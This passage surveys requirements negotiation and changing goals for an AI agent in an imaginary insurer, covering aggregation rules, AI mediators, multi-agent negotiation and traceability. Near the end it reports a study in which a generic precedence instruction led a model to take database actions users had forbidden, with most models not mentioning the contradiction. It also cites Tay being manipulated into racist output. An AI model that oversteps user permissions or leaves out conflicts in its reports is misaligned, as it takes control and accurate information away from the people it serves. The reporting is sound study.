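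Software that extracts memories from conversations caused further losses. The best of four systems preserved the complete conflict in 92 percent of cases, and the worst in 46 percent. The systems often kept relevant facts but dropped the context, date or source needed to interpret them. A record that contains "hold flagged claims" without "according to Fraud Control" would have the same defect.

Simple rules, such as always trusting the latest memory, the majority or a fixed ranking of sources, didn't solve the problem because they produce a single answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. Yang and colleagues instead had models first choose among six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, defer, or propose a reversible trial. This made the confidence of all three tested models more appropriate, but other results varied, and one model covered less of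 the relevant information than before.

These conflicts all concern one user, who could often settle them by supplying the missing context. If the insurer's departments disagree about values, there may be no missing fact to find, so the agent has to ask who can decide and whether they have done so. The agent can still give a useful conditional answer by setting out what each department's rule would mean for customers. A trial may also help, but it can't be fully undone. The insurer can withdraw a rule of immediately paying flagged claims under 100 euros, but it probably won't recover the money it has paid to dishonest claimants.

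## How can a disagreement be settled?

Suppose the insurer's eight-week trial has ended. Clearing a flagged claim now takes two days instead of three, but Service still wants every small claim paid within one day. The departments won't learn much more by waiting. They can negotiate until they all accept the same rule, or somebody can use an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice.

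### Negotiating an agreement

The best-known negotiation method in requirements engineering is WinWin, which the software engineer Barry Boehm and his colleagues at the University of Southern California developed in the 1990s. Boehm, Bose and colleagues (1994), in *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions*, complained that existing methods often considered only developers, users and customers. They wanted to include others with critical needs, such as the people who test and maintain a system and sometimes the general public. In WinWin, stakeholders build up four types of record in shared software:

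| Record | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Win condition | What one stakeholder needs from the result | Service: payment within one day |
| Issue | A conflict between win conditions | Clearing a flagged claim takes two days |
| Option | A possible way to resolve the issue | Pay flagged claims at once and audit a sample later |
| Agreement | An option that everyone accepts | The department heads adopt the audit |

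Before they ratify an agreement, the stakeholders check that it covers their win conditions, which may have changed during the talks.

*Developing groupware for requirements negotiation*, an account of four generations of this software, argues that requirements emerge as people negotiate, rather than existing as a complete set for analysts to discover. This view fits questions the insurer has never settled, such as the one about bank statements, better than promises it has already made.

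Egyed and Boehm's *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns* covers two rounds of WinWin negotiations. In 1995, 23 teams of three negotiated the requirements for an imaginary library system. In 1996, 14 teams of six did so for real digital libraries, and their results were even harder to reproduce. Any agreement the insurer's departments reached would therefore probably be one of several they could have reached.

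Other results are more encouraging. In projects that used WinWin for library archives, most win conditions never became part of an issue, so the participants could concentrate on the few that did. *From Requirements Negotiation to Software Architectural Decisions* reports that the method generally increases cooperation and trust but can't guarantee agreement. The library teams probably also had less to lose than Fraud Control, whose staff numbers may depend on how many claims it checks.

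### Looking behind positions

Easterbrook distinguishes negotiation from bargaining. In bargaining, each side states its terms and gives up some of them until they agree. At the insurer, this could produce a promise to pay within a day and a half, which would break Service's rule and still leave Fraud Control too little time.

In negotiation, as Easterbrook uses the word, the parties look for a new solution that satisfies everyone. They start with their interests, which are the reasons behind the terms each side has committed itself to. Easterbrook retells the case of a manager who wanted staff to use a new form for their weekly reports, but the staff preferred the old one. They didn't have time to fill in the new form, and the manager needed information that the old form left out. An argument about which form was better would have missed both reasons. Once the reasons are known, somebody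 can suggest a third form that is short and includes the missing information.

His method has three phases. The parties first explore the conflict, listing the issues behind it and agreeing how to measure whether a solution deals with each one. They then generate many options without discarding any early, and finally check each option against the issues. Suppose Service says customers can't manage for long without a phone, and Fraud Control says it rarely gets money back from dishonest claimants. The insurer could pay a repair shop directly. An honest customer would soon have a working phone, and someone with an undamaged phone would get no cash.

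Easterbrook doubted that an algorithm could resolve conflicts, because good solutions take creativity. His tool, Synoptic, showed descriptions side by side and prompted people to state the assumptions behind the differences. A language model can now suggest something like the repair-shop rule in seconds, so this reason for doubt has weakened. But somebody still has to find out whether the shops would cooperate and what the departments think of it.

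More discussion doesn't always help. Easterbrook cites research in which communication reduced conflict only up to a point. In his account, people first clear up their misunderstandings and then discover the details on which they really disagree. It also isn't always worth looking for a solution that satisfies everyone. A compromise may be better when time is short or goals are directly opposed, and one side may give way when the issue matters far more to the other.

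### Scoring the options

If the negotiators have several options and no obvious winner, they can score them. In and Olson, in *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference Analysis*, add this to WinWin. The stakeholders agree on a list of criteria. Each stakeholder then scores every option on every criterion and gives each criterion a weight. The value of option $j$ to that stakeholder is

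$$V_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the option's score on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion and $k$ is the number of criteria.

Suppose the insurer is considering three rules for flagged small claims. It could pay them at once, check every one before paying, or pay at once and audit a sample later. Finance cares about staff time and payouts. It scores each rule on both from 0 to 10, where 10 is cheapest, and gives staff time a weight of 0.75 and payouts 0.25.

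| Option | Staff time | Payouts | Value to Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Check first | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Audit later | 4 | 8 | 5 |

If Finance swapped the two weights, all three options would have a value of 7. So its preference for paying at once depends on how much it cares about staff time, which the agent can ask about directly.

In and Olson stress that the scores are a starting point for discussion. In their example, an online library, the user gives the most elaborate design the top score for functionality, while the system's designer gives it 0.25 out of 1. The two could usefully discuss why their scores differ. However, In and Olson extrapolated the example from a hypothetical case, so it doesn't show that scoring helps real stakeholders agree.

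Talks may also end without agreement. The researchers In, Kazman and Olson mention that the responsible manager can then decide, or the group can hold a vote. They think a manager's decision seems less arbitrary if everybody has had a say first, and warn that the losers of a vote may not accept the result.

### Five rules, three different answers

Suppose Service and Fraud Control score the options too:

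| Option | Service | Fraud Control | Finance | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 10 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit later | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 150 |

The agent could now apply any of five rules:

- Choosing the highest sum means paying at once.
- A majority of first choices gives the same result, because Service and Finance both like paying at once best.
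- Choosing the option whose lowest score is highest means auditing later.
- The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, also leads to auditing later.
- Giving Fraud Control the last word means checking first.

The Nash product multiplies everyone's gains over what they would get if the talks failed:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s score for an option, and $d_i$ is their score for no agreement. The table assumes $d_i = 0$ for every department.

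The departments' wishes are the same in all five cases, so an agent that reports "the insurer prefers to pay at once" has both read the scores and chosen a rule. Similarly, the outcome in the discursive dilemma depended on what the managers voted on.

Each rule is defensible. The sum counts every point of benefit, but it can select a result that Fraud Control rates at zero. The lowest-score rule protects the department that does worst but ignores the other departments' scores. It would select auditing later, whose lowest score is 5, over a new option with scores of 10, 4 and 10. The Nash product would select the new option, because its scores multiply to 400 and those for auditing later multiply to 150, but it would still reject any option that a department rates at zero.

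The sum also depends on the scale each stakeholder uses. If Fraud Control used a scale from 0 to 20 and doubled its scores, checking first would have the highest sum, at 23. The Nash product would double for every option, so the ranking would stay the same.

The Nash product depends on what happens without a deal. If the insurer kept holding flagged claims until they were cleared, Fraud Control might give that outcome a 6. None of the three options would then leave every department better off than no agreement, and Fraud Control could comfortably let the talks fail.

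### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings has to give something up. His theorem covers rules that take people's rankings of three or more options and return a ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings, and its result is consistent. If the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
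- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how its members rank A against B.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group always adopts.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority votes on pairs of options, for example, can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose Service now ranks audits last, because being asked to return money upsets customers more than waiting does, and Finance ranks audits first.

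| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Pay at once | Check first | Audit later |
| Fraud Control | Check first | Audit later | Pay at once |
| Finance | Audit later | Pay at once | Check first |

When managers vote on options two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can sometimes choose the result. Two departments out of three prefer paying at once to checking first, two prefer checking first to auditing later, and two prefer auditing later to paying at once. If the managers begin with paying against checking, paying wins but then loses to auditing. If they begin with checking against auditing, checking wins but then loses to paying at once.

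Scores carry more information than rankings because they show how strongly people feel. If a point means the same to every department, adding up the scores satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores. But if nobody can compare Service's points with Fraud Control's, no method can satisfy all of these conditions. The Nash product doesn't need that comparison, but it gives up the third condition because its ranking of two options can depend on how people score the failure to agree.

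An agent that adds up departments' scores has to assume that the scores are comparable. Asking everybody to use a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't make them comparable, because one department's 10 may mean "we would enjoy this" while another's means "we can't do our job without it."

### Gaining by exaggerating

Even if the points are comparable, the departments may not report them honestly. Fraud Control's true score for auditing later is 5. If it reports 10, the sum for that option rises from 16 to 21 and beats the 19 for paying at once. Fraud Control then gets an outcome worth 5 to it instead of 0. Service could respond by reporting 3 instead of 6, which would lower the sum to 18 and make paying at once the winner again. The reported scores would then be a poor guide to what either department wants.

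This problem affects AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it doesn't know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. When those people want different things, each may gain by misleading the machine, whereas a single person has every reason to help it learn.

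In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this case. A method is "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When people's preferences can take any form and they lose nothing by giving demonstrations, the only straightforward methods are those that limit the outcome to two possibilities, those that leave the choice to a single person, and random mixtures of such methods. If Fraud Control has the last word, nobody gains by lying, but most companies would be unwilling to give it that much power.

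The follow-up shows that working out a good lie is feasible in practice for a widely used family of learning methods, because a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration. The researchers cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real case of exaggeration. Pranksters sent it extremely racist messages and got it to make racist comments in less than a day.

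Misleading the machine is less attractive when it costs something. Suppose the agent learns by watching people do their own work, and person $i$ tries to maximize

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what the person does, $\tau_{-i}$ is what the others do, and $g$ is the machine's resulting action. $R_i$ measures how much the person likes an outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and $\beta$ is how much the person's own work matters compared with the machine's action.

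At the insurer, each department might handle some flagged claims its own way for a few weeks before the agent proposes a rule. If Fraud Control honestly checks everything, it gets $10\beta$ from its own work and 0 from the agent's later choice to pay at once. If it pretends to favor audits and the agent then chooses them, it gets $5\beta + 5$. Honesty is better for Fraud Control when $\beta$ is greater than 1, that is, when those few weeks matter more to it than the rule that follows.

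Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always best if payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to $M$ and $\beta$ is greater than $M$. With scores up to 10, the departments would have to care over ten times as much about the trial weeks as about the final rule, which is unlikely. A smaller $\beta$ can still help. In a vote among three people on three options, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 cut the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. The insurer's agent should therefore trust scores less than past decisions in which a department gave something up, such as Fraud Control's choice to use scarce staff hours on one type of claim.

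### Agreed norms instead of summed preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on, instead of trying to maximize people's combined preferences.

They first set out the main theoretical argument for adding up preferences, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system choose rationally in the sense of expected utility theory, which means that a score for each outcome can represent their preferences, even between gambles. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system's score must then be a weighted sum of the people's scores:

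$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Tan and colleagues question the theorem's assumptions. People may be unable to compare two options even for themselves, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss takes a moral judgment that the theorem doesn't supply. They also point out that the preferences people report are only evidence of what matters. Even if most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, for instance, the copyright holders might still deserve a veto.

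At the insurer, the departments might agree that a claims assistant must tell every customer the status of their claim within a day, never accuse anyone without evidence, and not release money while an investigator is working on the case. Each norm applies no matter how many points someone would gain by breaking it. People can also discuss norms without inventing numbers, and a customer or auditor can check whether the assistant has followed them.

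I would not treat this as a complete alternative, because people can disagree about norms too.

Service might reject the norm on releasing money for the same reason it now rejects Fraud Control's rule. The three norms also don't specify which flagged claims an investigator should look at, so the departments would still need a way to choose. Tan and colleagues accept that aggregation rules can be useful as practical procedures, but they object to treating the total as the goal itself.

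### AI as a mediator

An AI system could also help the departments reach their own agreement. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes how it works. One language model reads the participants' opinions and drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly people would endorse each draft. The participants then criticize a statement, and the system revises it.

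The researchers tested the system in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided after the process. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. At the insurer, a revised statement might therefore lean toward Fraud Control, which the departments may find fair but should know about.

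*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that searching for consensus can conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason their way to disagreement. A company also faces a practical risk, because a system that looks for statements everyone will endorse could easily settle on a vague one, such as "handle small claims efficiently." The insurer should ask what any agreed statement would mean for a flagged claim that arrives tomorrow.

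Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave participants in disputes an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped people find deals that were better for both sides, but this result was only marginally significant. An experienced mediator might have done better than the novices.

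Mediation still takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants have to read, write and return as the discussion continues. It therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. The insurer has only three department heads, so it needs this less, though busy managers might like the idea.

### Agents that negotiate in assigned roles

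Some requirements tools let AI agents do all the negotiating. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses five agents, one each for safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, and ethics and compliance. All five run on GPT-4o-mini and differ only in their prompts. Their input is a project description of 58 to 323 words.

Each agent writes its own requirements. Software picks out pairs of requirements with very similar wording, and the model decides whether the two duplicate each other, compete for limited resources or logically contradict each other. The agents then have up to three rounds to propose, criticize and revise. If they can't agree, the system combines their requirements using priority weights, which are equal unless somebody changes them.

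In one example, the safety agent for a self-driving car allowed 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, to leave time for thorough checks, while the efficiency agent allowed only 30. They agreed on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds in at least 99 percent of cases, and a slower check that runs separately when something looks wrong. This is the kind of solution Easterbrook had in mind, because it gives both sides what they need.

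Across five test projects, QUARE reached such agreements on only 25.0 percent of the conflicts it detected. MARE, an earlier system that Cheng and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, resolved 66.7 percent. But QUARE detected 3.2 times as many conflicts, so it resolved about 20 percent more in total. QUARE settled the other three quarters of its conflicts with a weighted combination, using the priority weights.

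QUARE's final requirements were 94.9 percent similar to the agents' first drafts. Cheng and colleagues present this as preserving what stakeholders intended, but no stakeholder wrote those drafts. The requirements also covered 98.2 percent of the relevant clauses in safety and security standards, compared with about 48 percent for the earlier systems. This result is weak evidence about negotiation, because QUARE has a separate step that looks up those clauses and the earlier systems don't.

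*ArgRE*, by mostly the same team, gives a formal reason for each decision. It treats every proposal, objection and revision as an argument that can attack other arguments. The cautious version of the procedure accepts each argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

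Suppose Service proposes paying all small claims within a day. Fraud Control objects that clearance takes two days, so Service revises its proposal to cover only unflagged claims. The revision attacks both the original proposal and the objection. Since nothing attacks the revision, the procedure accepts it and rejects the other two, and the record shows why flagged claims are no longer covered. If two proposals attack each other, the cautious version of the procedure accepts neither and leaves the decision to people. Another version uses priority weights to choose between them.

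Three raters scored how well each system's output justified 21 requirements, giving *ArgRE* an average of 4.32 out of 5 and a version without formal arguments 3.07. The comparison favored *ArgRE* because the raters saw only a list of final requirements from the other version, with no reasons. The raters also agreed only weakly (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). Coverage of the standards fell from 98.2 to 84.7 percent, mostly because the procedure discarded intermediate proposals that later ones had replaced.

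Neither experiment shows that real departments would accept what the agents agreed on. *ArgRE* explicitly leaves open whether its negotiations represent real conflicts between stakeholders. An agent playing Fraud Control can't lose staff and doesn't answer to a director, so it risks nothing by conceding. Like any simulated stakeholder, it also lacks private facts such as the 300-euro promise. And because one model plays every role, the agents may share assumptions that the real department heads don't. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that methods based on panels of experts work because the experts differ.

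Role-playing agents can still help prepare a negotiation. They might come up with the repair-shop rule or notice that an option has no deadline. The insurer could test them by having them negotiate a dispute the departments have already settled, without showing them the outcome, and comparing their result with the real one. Even if the agents usually predicted the outcome correctly, the department heads would still have to agree to any settlement of the next dispute themselves.

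### Conflicts between people

Ma, Hall and colleagues argue in *Using Mediation Theory to Build a Requirements Conflict Resolution Model* that requirements researchers usually treat conflict as a technical problem that makes a specification inconsistent. They prefer a definition that includes the negative emotions people feel when others disagree with them or get in the way of their goals. By that definition, editing the specification can remove an inconsistency without resolving the conflict.

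Ma and colleagues cite a company whose manufacturing and production specialists pushed through a new planning system. Purchasing and marketing saw the company's problems differently and didn't believe the system would solve them, and a perfectly consistent specification would not have changed their minds. The system eventually failed, which Ma and colleagues blame on poor management of the conflict.

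The criticism applies well to QUARE, which looks for conflicts by comparing sentences. It is less fair to Easterbrook, who Ma and colleagues say sees conflict resolution as pure negotiation. He made a similar complaint about software methods in his 1991 paper, and he took much of his approach from research on how people behave in groups.

Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts act as mediators, using a method from family and workplace disputes called narrative mediation.

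 the mediator listens to each side's story of the conflict, helps people see it from another point of view, and works with them on a version they can share. At the insurer, Service may tell a story about colleagues who treat every customer as a thief, and Fraud Control one about colleagues who give money away and leave others to explain the losses. A two-day deadline won't end that quarrel, and either department may keep finding fault with the new rule because of it. Ma and colleagues argue for the method without testing it in this paper, so its value for software projects remains uncertain here.

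They also observe that analysts who mediate are rarely neutral, because the client or the supplier employs them. The same is true of an AI agent. If Service commissioned it and wrote its instructions, Fraud Control has good reason to read those instructions before accepting any option the agent proposes.

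## What happens when the goals change?

Suppose Service, Fraud Control and Finance finally agree that the insurer will pay flagged claims under 500 euros immediately and audit half of them afterwards. The agent writes this rule into the manual. Four months later, somebody asks the agent to end these immediate payments. Before changing anything, the agent needs to know why, because the reason determines whom to consult and how much of the agreement still stands.

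### Four reasons for the same request

| Reason | Example at the insurer | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Criminal gangs start making phone claims | The figures behind the rule have moved, but the same people still want the same things |
| The people in charge changed | A new head of Service cares more about losses than speed | The request follows an appointment, and the figures haven't moved |
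| People learned from a result | Service finds that customers hate being asked to return money | The same person is asking, and can point to something that happened under the rule |
| The first statement was wrong | The departments had agreed to exclude phones, but the agent left that out | The rule differs from the minutes, or never fit the facts |

The agent could first ask, "Would you have wanted this four months ago?" If the answer is yes, the first statement may have been wrong. If the answer is no, the agent can ask what has happened since. People misremember what they wanted, so the agent should compare the answer with its dated interview notes. More than one reason can apply, for example when directors replace the head of Service because losses have risen.

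### Systems that change what people want from them

The computer scientist Meir Lehman argued in a 1980 paper that some software will always need changing, however well its developers understood the original problem. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), an article about Lehman's paper, explains that some programs solve problems a specification can completely define, such as sorting a list of numbers, while others carry out a human activity, such as paying claims. Once people use a program of the second kind, it has "become a part of the world it models," and its effects change what people need from it.

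At the insurer, fast payment may encourage customers to claim for scratches they used to ignore, and dishonest people may learn which claims get paid without a check. By speeding up payment as intended, the new rule would then lead Fraud Control to want more checks. More interviews at the start could have revealed this risk, but not how many people would respond to the rule.

Lehman also proposed several laws of software evolution, including that software of this kind must keep changing or become less useful. A reader objected in a comment on the article that Lehman had very little data. The argument about feedback doesn't need much data, but it also doesn't show how fast requirements change.

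*Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) measured how much requirements changed during one release of a large business software product. The study used the company's change request forms, project documents and interviews with its managers. Of 78 change requests during the 16-month project, 42 concerned requirements. The researchers calculated the rate of change in each period by dividing the number of requirements that developers added, deleted or modified by the total number of requirements. This rate peaked at 16.85 percent in May 2002, as reviews of the requirements were finishing, and fell below 1 percent by October. The paper gives an overall rate of 6 percent, which seems to be a monthly average, since the monthly rates add up to about 41 percent.

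The three main causes were changing market demands, developers' better understanding of the product, and the company's own goals and policies. These roughly match the first three reasons in the table. The fourth was less common, though developers added two requirements that earlier work had missed. The most common reason for adding a requirement was to improve the design, usually after developers had learned more (8 of 21 requests).

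One release at one company isn't enough to establish a typical rate of change. These changes also happened before customers used the release, so the study provides little evidence about the feedback Lehman described. But it does show that reasons can easily get lost even with a formal change process, since the company's forms contained little information about why anyone wanted the changes.

### Keeping the reason with the rule

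Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to its source and forward to everything that depends on it. Easterbrook (2004) explains in *Lecture 11* that projects often neglect it because recording the links takes a lot of work, and the people who do that work rarely benefit later. Tools of the time also failed to provide basic information, such as where a requirement came from and who was currently responsible for it.

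Easterbrook takes these questions from the researchers Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, who also asked whom to notify of a proposed change and what a project would lose if a particular person left. They found the usual "author" field too crude and split it into three roles. One person prompts a requirement and answers for its consequences, another decides its content, and a third writes it down. An AI agent that drafts the insurer's manual has only the third role. If the manual named the agent as the author, a later reader wouldn't know whom to ask.

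An agent can record links cheaply because it is already reading the interviews and writing the rules. For the new rule, it might keep this record:

> Rule: Pay flagged claims under 500 euros at once, and audit half of them afterwards.
>
> Reason: Service wants customers to have their money within a day.
>
> Assumption: At most 15 percent of flagged claims are false. The trial found 8 percent.
>
> Source of the figures: Fraud Control's report on the trial.
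>
> Agreed by: The heads of Service, Fraud Control and Finance.
>
> If the assumption fails: Hold flagged claims until cleared, and tell all three heads and the call center manager.

The 15 percent figure assumes that the average small claim is worth 200 euros and that checks catch every false claim. Checking a claim costs 30 euros, so checking 100 flagged claims costs 3,000 euros, the same as paying 15 false ones. Paying without checking is therefore cheaper as long as fewer than 15 percent of flagged claims are false.

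The insurer also needs to control who changes the rule. In traditional change management, the team shares a baseline, which is a stable, approved version of a document. Anyone who wants to change it submits a request, and a review board considers the requests together, including how they affect each other. At the insurer, this would stop the agent from granting a request from Service on Monday and a conflicting one from Fraud Control on Tuesday.

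### Watching the assumptions

A written assumption is more useful if somebody checks whether it still holds. In 1995, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed adding code to running systems to find out how well they meet their requirements. The code could warn people when a system is operating in conditions its designers hadn't planned for.

Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, developed a way to state how often a requirement or assumption may fail. They call such statements awareness requirements, and their examples come from a system for dispatching ambulances:

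| What the requirement limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Failures of an assumption | Communication networks work 99 percent of the time |
| Failures over a period | Dispatching an ambulance fails at most once a week |
| A worsening trend | Success at avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances doesn't fall two months in a row |
| Time taken | Staff decide within five minutes whether a call is a duplicate |
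| Failures of another awareness requirement | The weekly target for database searches is met in at least 75 percent of weeks |

*Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, applies a similar idea to obstacles, since how often a system meets its requirements depends on how often adverse conditions interfere.

The period an agent measures over matters as much as the limit it sets. The insurer audits 20 of the roughly 40 small claims it flags each week. An agent could raise an alarm whenever more than 15 percent of a week's audited claims were false. But even if the true share of false claims stayed at 8 percent, it would raise a false alarm in about 7 percent of weeks, or nearly four times a year. If it waited for four weeks of audits, or 80 claims, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 1 percent per four-week period,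 but a real rise in fraud could continue for up to a month before the alarm.

Repeated alarms can also tempt people to lower the standard. In the ambulance example, 60 percent of ambulances should arrive within 10 minutes and 80 percent within 15. If they don't, the system messages its users. To avoid repeating the message, Souza and colleagues suggest lowering both targets by 10 percentage points, so the system sends another only if the service gets worse. This makes sense for messages, but changing only the message threshold, not the target, would be safer. Otherwise, the insurer's software could raise a 15 percent limit to 25 percent without anyone deciding to accept more fraud.

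### Switching to an alternative

A goal model records alternative ways of achieving the same goal, so a running system can use it to find another option when an assumption fails. *Exploiting Requirements Variability for Software Customization and Adaptation* (Lapouchnian, 2011) demonstrates this with a program that checks a company's email.

The program can connect to the company's network directly, through a virtual private network (VPN) or by dial-up line. All three are secure, but the direct connection is cheapest, so the program uses it in the office. Each option has a precondition. When the user goes home, the program detects an internet connection but no direct access to the company's network, so it drops the direct option and chooses the VPN, the cheaper of the other two.

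The program also switches when the user's priorities change. It can announce new mail with a sound, with a visual alert or not at all, depending on whether the user would rather respond quickly or avoid interruptions. But it can't detect this preference, so the user has to set it. Lapouchnian adds that users may need to approve changes that affect them directly.

This division suits the insurer. Software can measure the share of false claims and switch to holding flagged claims when that share passes 15 percent, because the departments agreed to that in advance. It can't detect that Service now cares less about speed. It can also choose only among the options in the model, so a better option outside the model has to come from people or an agent.

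### A fraud wave

Suppose four weeks of audits find that 24 of 80 claims, or 30 percent, were false. Of the 40 phone claims, 22 were false (55 percent), compared with 2 of the other 40 (5 percent).

The agent looks up the assumption and finds the rule that depends on it. As agreed, it puts flagged claims on hold and tells the people named in the record. It doesn't need to reopen the rules on one-day payment for unflagged claims or on bank statements, since neither depends on how many flagged claims are false.

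The agent then asks each department about the part it knows. Fraud Control can say whether the false phone claims have something in common, such as forged receipts from one shop. Service can say whether customers still need a working phone as urgently as before. Finance can say whether it would pay for more investigators. The agent can also suggest holding only phone claims, because the original assumption is still true for luggage and bumpers. That would be a new rule, so the three department heads would have to agree to it.

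Old records may contain a better answer. During the negotiation, the departments considered paying repair shops directly. If the agent recorded why they rejected the idea, it can ask whether the objection still applies.

The agent should also find out whether the rule attracted the fraud. If insurers that still check flagged claims saw the same rise, the rule probably isn't the cause. If only this insurer saw a rise, dishonest claimants may have learned that it pays before checking, and some of the fraud may disappear once it stops doing so.

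An agent with only the final rule would keep paying flagged claims immediately. Every payment would follow the manual, and software tests would find nothing wrong. If the agent noticed the losses, it would have to guess what to change. It might start checking all 50,000 small claims a year, or follow the first angry message from Fraud Control and break a promise to Service that it didn't know about.

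### Which statement failed?

The fraud wave made an assumption false, but other failures need different repairs. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) presents REAL, a framework for systems that learn from data. It builds on Jackson's relation $E, S \vdash R$, in which domain knowledge $E$ and specification $S$ together entail requirement $R$. If a system does what $S$ describes and $R$ still fails, at least one of the three needs revising. The domain knowledge may be false or incomplete, the requirement may be vague or unrealistic, or the specification may be inadequate.

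The researchers tried the framework on a simulated car that should brake for pedestrians. The car failed to detect children reliably, and in one set of tests it hit the child every time. They tried several repairs:

- A larger detection model was more accurate but 28 percent slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Retraining the original model on 1,000 images of children eliminated collisions in the scenarios that had failed in normal weather.
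- Braking gently when the model was unsure, without retraining it, cut child collisions to 2 in 25 runs.
- The researchers also made the requirement more precise, by stating how far the car must be able to see and what braking it guarantees when detection is uncertain.

The first three repairs change the specification and can be tested in the simulator. The last one changes what the car is guaranteed to do, and Bennaceur and colleagues leave such decisions to people. They don't claim to have measured how much the framework helped, since retraining could have worked without it. The evidence also comes from only one simplified system.

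The framework helps an agent avoid automatically editing the rule after every failure. But a team can still meet a requirement on paper by narrowing the conditions under which it applies, such as by excluding fog. At the insurer, somebody could declare that the fraud limit doesn't apply during fraud waves. The agent should report such a change as a weaker promise, even if the text of the requirement stays the same.

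### When memory contradicts the manual

After the fraud wave, the manual may still require paying flagged claims at once, while the agent remembers that Fraud Control asked it to hold them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested what agents do in such conflicts. Each of 52 scenarios gave a model a remembered fact about a user, a written procedure that contradicted it, and a task that didn't favor either. For example, the user had always installed software on an old server, but the procedure required a new one.

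Three open-weight models completed 1,383 runs. The table shows how often they followed the procedure, as a percentage of runs with a clear winner. In each cell, the first number is for runs without guidance, and the second is for runs with an instruction that the procedure takes "absolute and total precedence."

| Model | Facts | Format of the answer | Steps to follow | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
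| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 41 | 39 → 65 | 48 → 36 | 77 → 92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 → 87 | 32 → 83 | 84 → 92 | 97 → 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88 → 100 | 87 → 97 | 94 → 100 | 28 → 90 |

The models did not consistently follow one source over the other, and the order of the sources also affected which one they followed. When the procedure came closer to the task, all three models followed it more often in conflicts over facts and steps, but the two Llama models followed it less often in conflicts over format.

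The most worrying result concerns permissions. In these scenarios, the procedure required an action that the user had forbidden, such as changing a database without approval. GPT-OSS-20B usually avoided the action until it received the general instruction about precedence, which didn't mention safety or permissions. An insurer could remove a safeguard in the same way if it tried to settle minor contradictions by telling its agent that "the manual always wins."

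The models did not mention the contradiction in 89 percent of runs. This is partly because the test scored only one response per run. Models that called a tool almost never wrote any text with the call, and they might have mentioned the contradiction in a later message. But even among the responses that contained text, 70 percent did not mention it. A word-matching rule classified these responses and may have missed some warnings.

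Pandey wrote all the scenarios alone and tested no leading closed models, so the rates may not apply to an agent the insurer would buy. Stronger models might make better use of dates and sources, if somebody records them. "Hold flagged claims" is hard to weigh against the manual on its own. If the record adds "Fraud Control asked for this on October 6, and the three heads have not yet approved it," the agent can see that the request is newer than the rule but hasn't replaced it.

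### How quickly should an agent follow a change?

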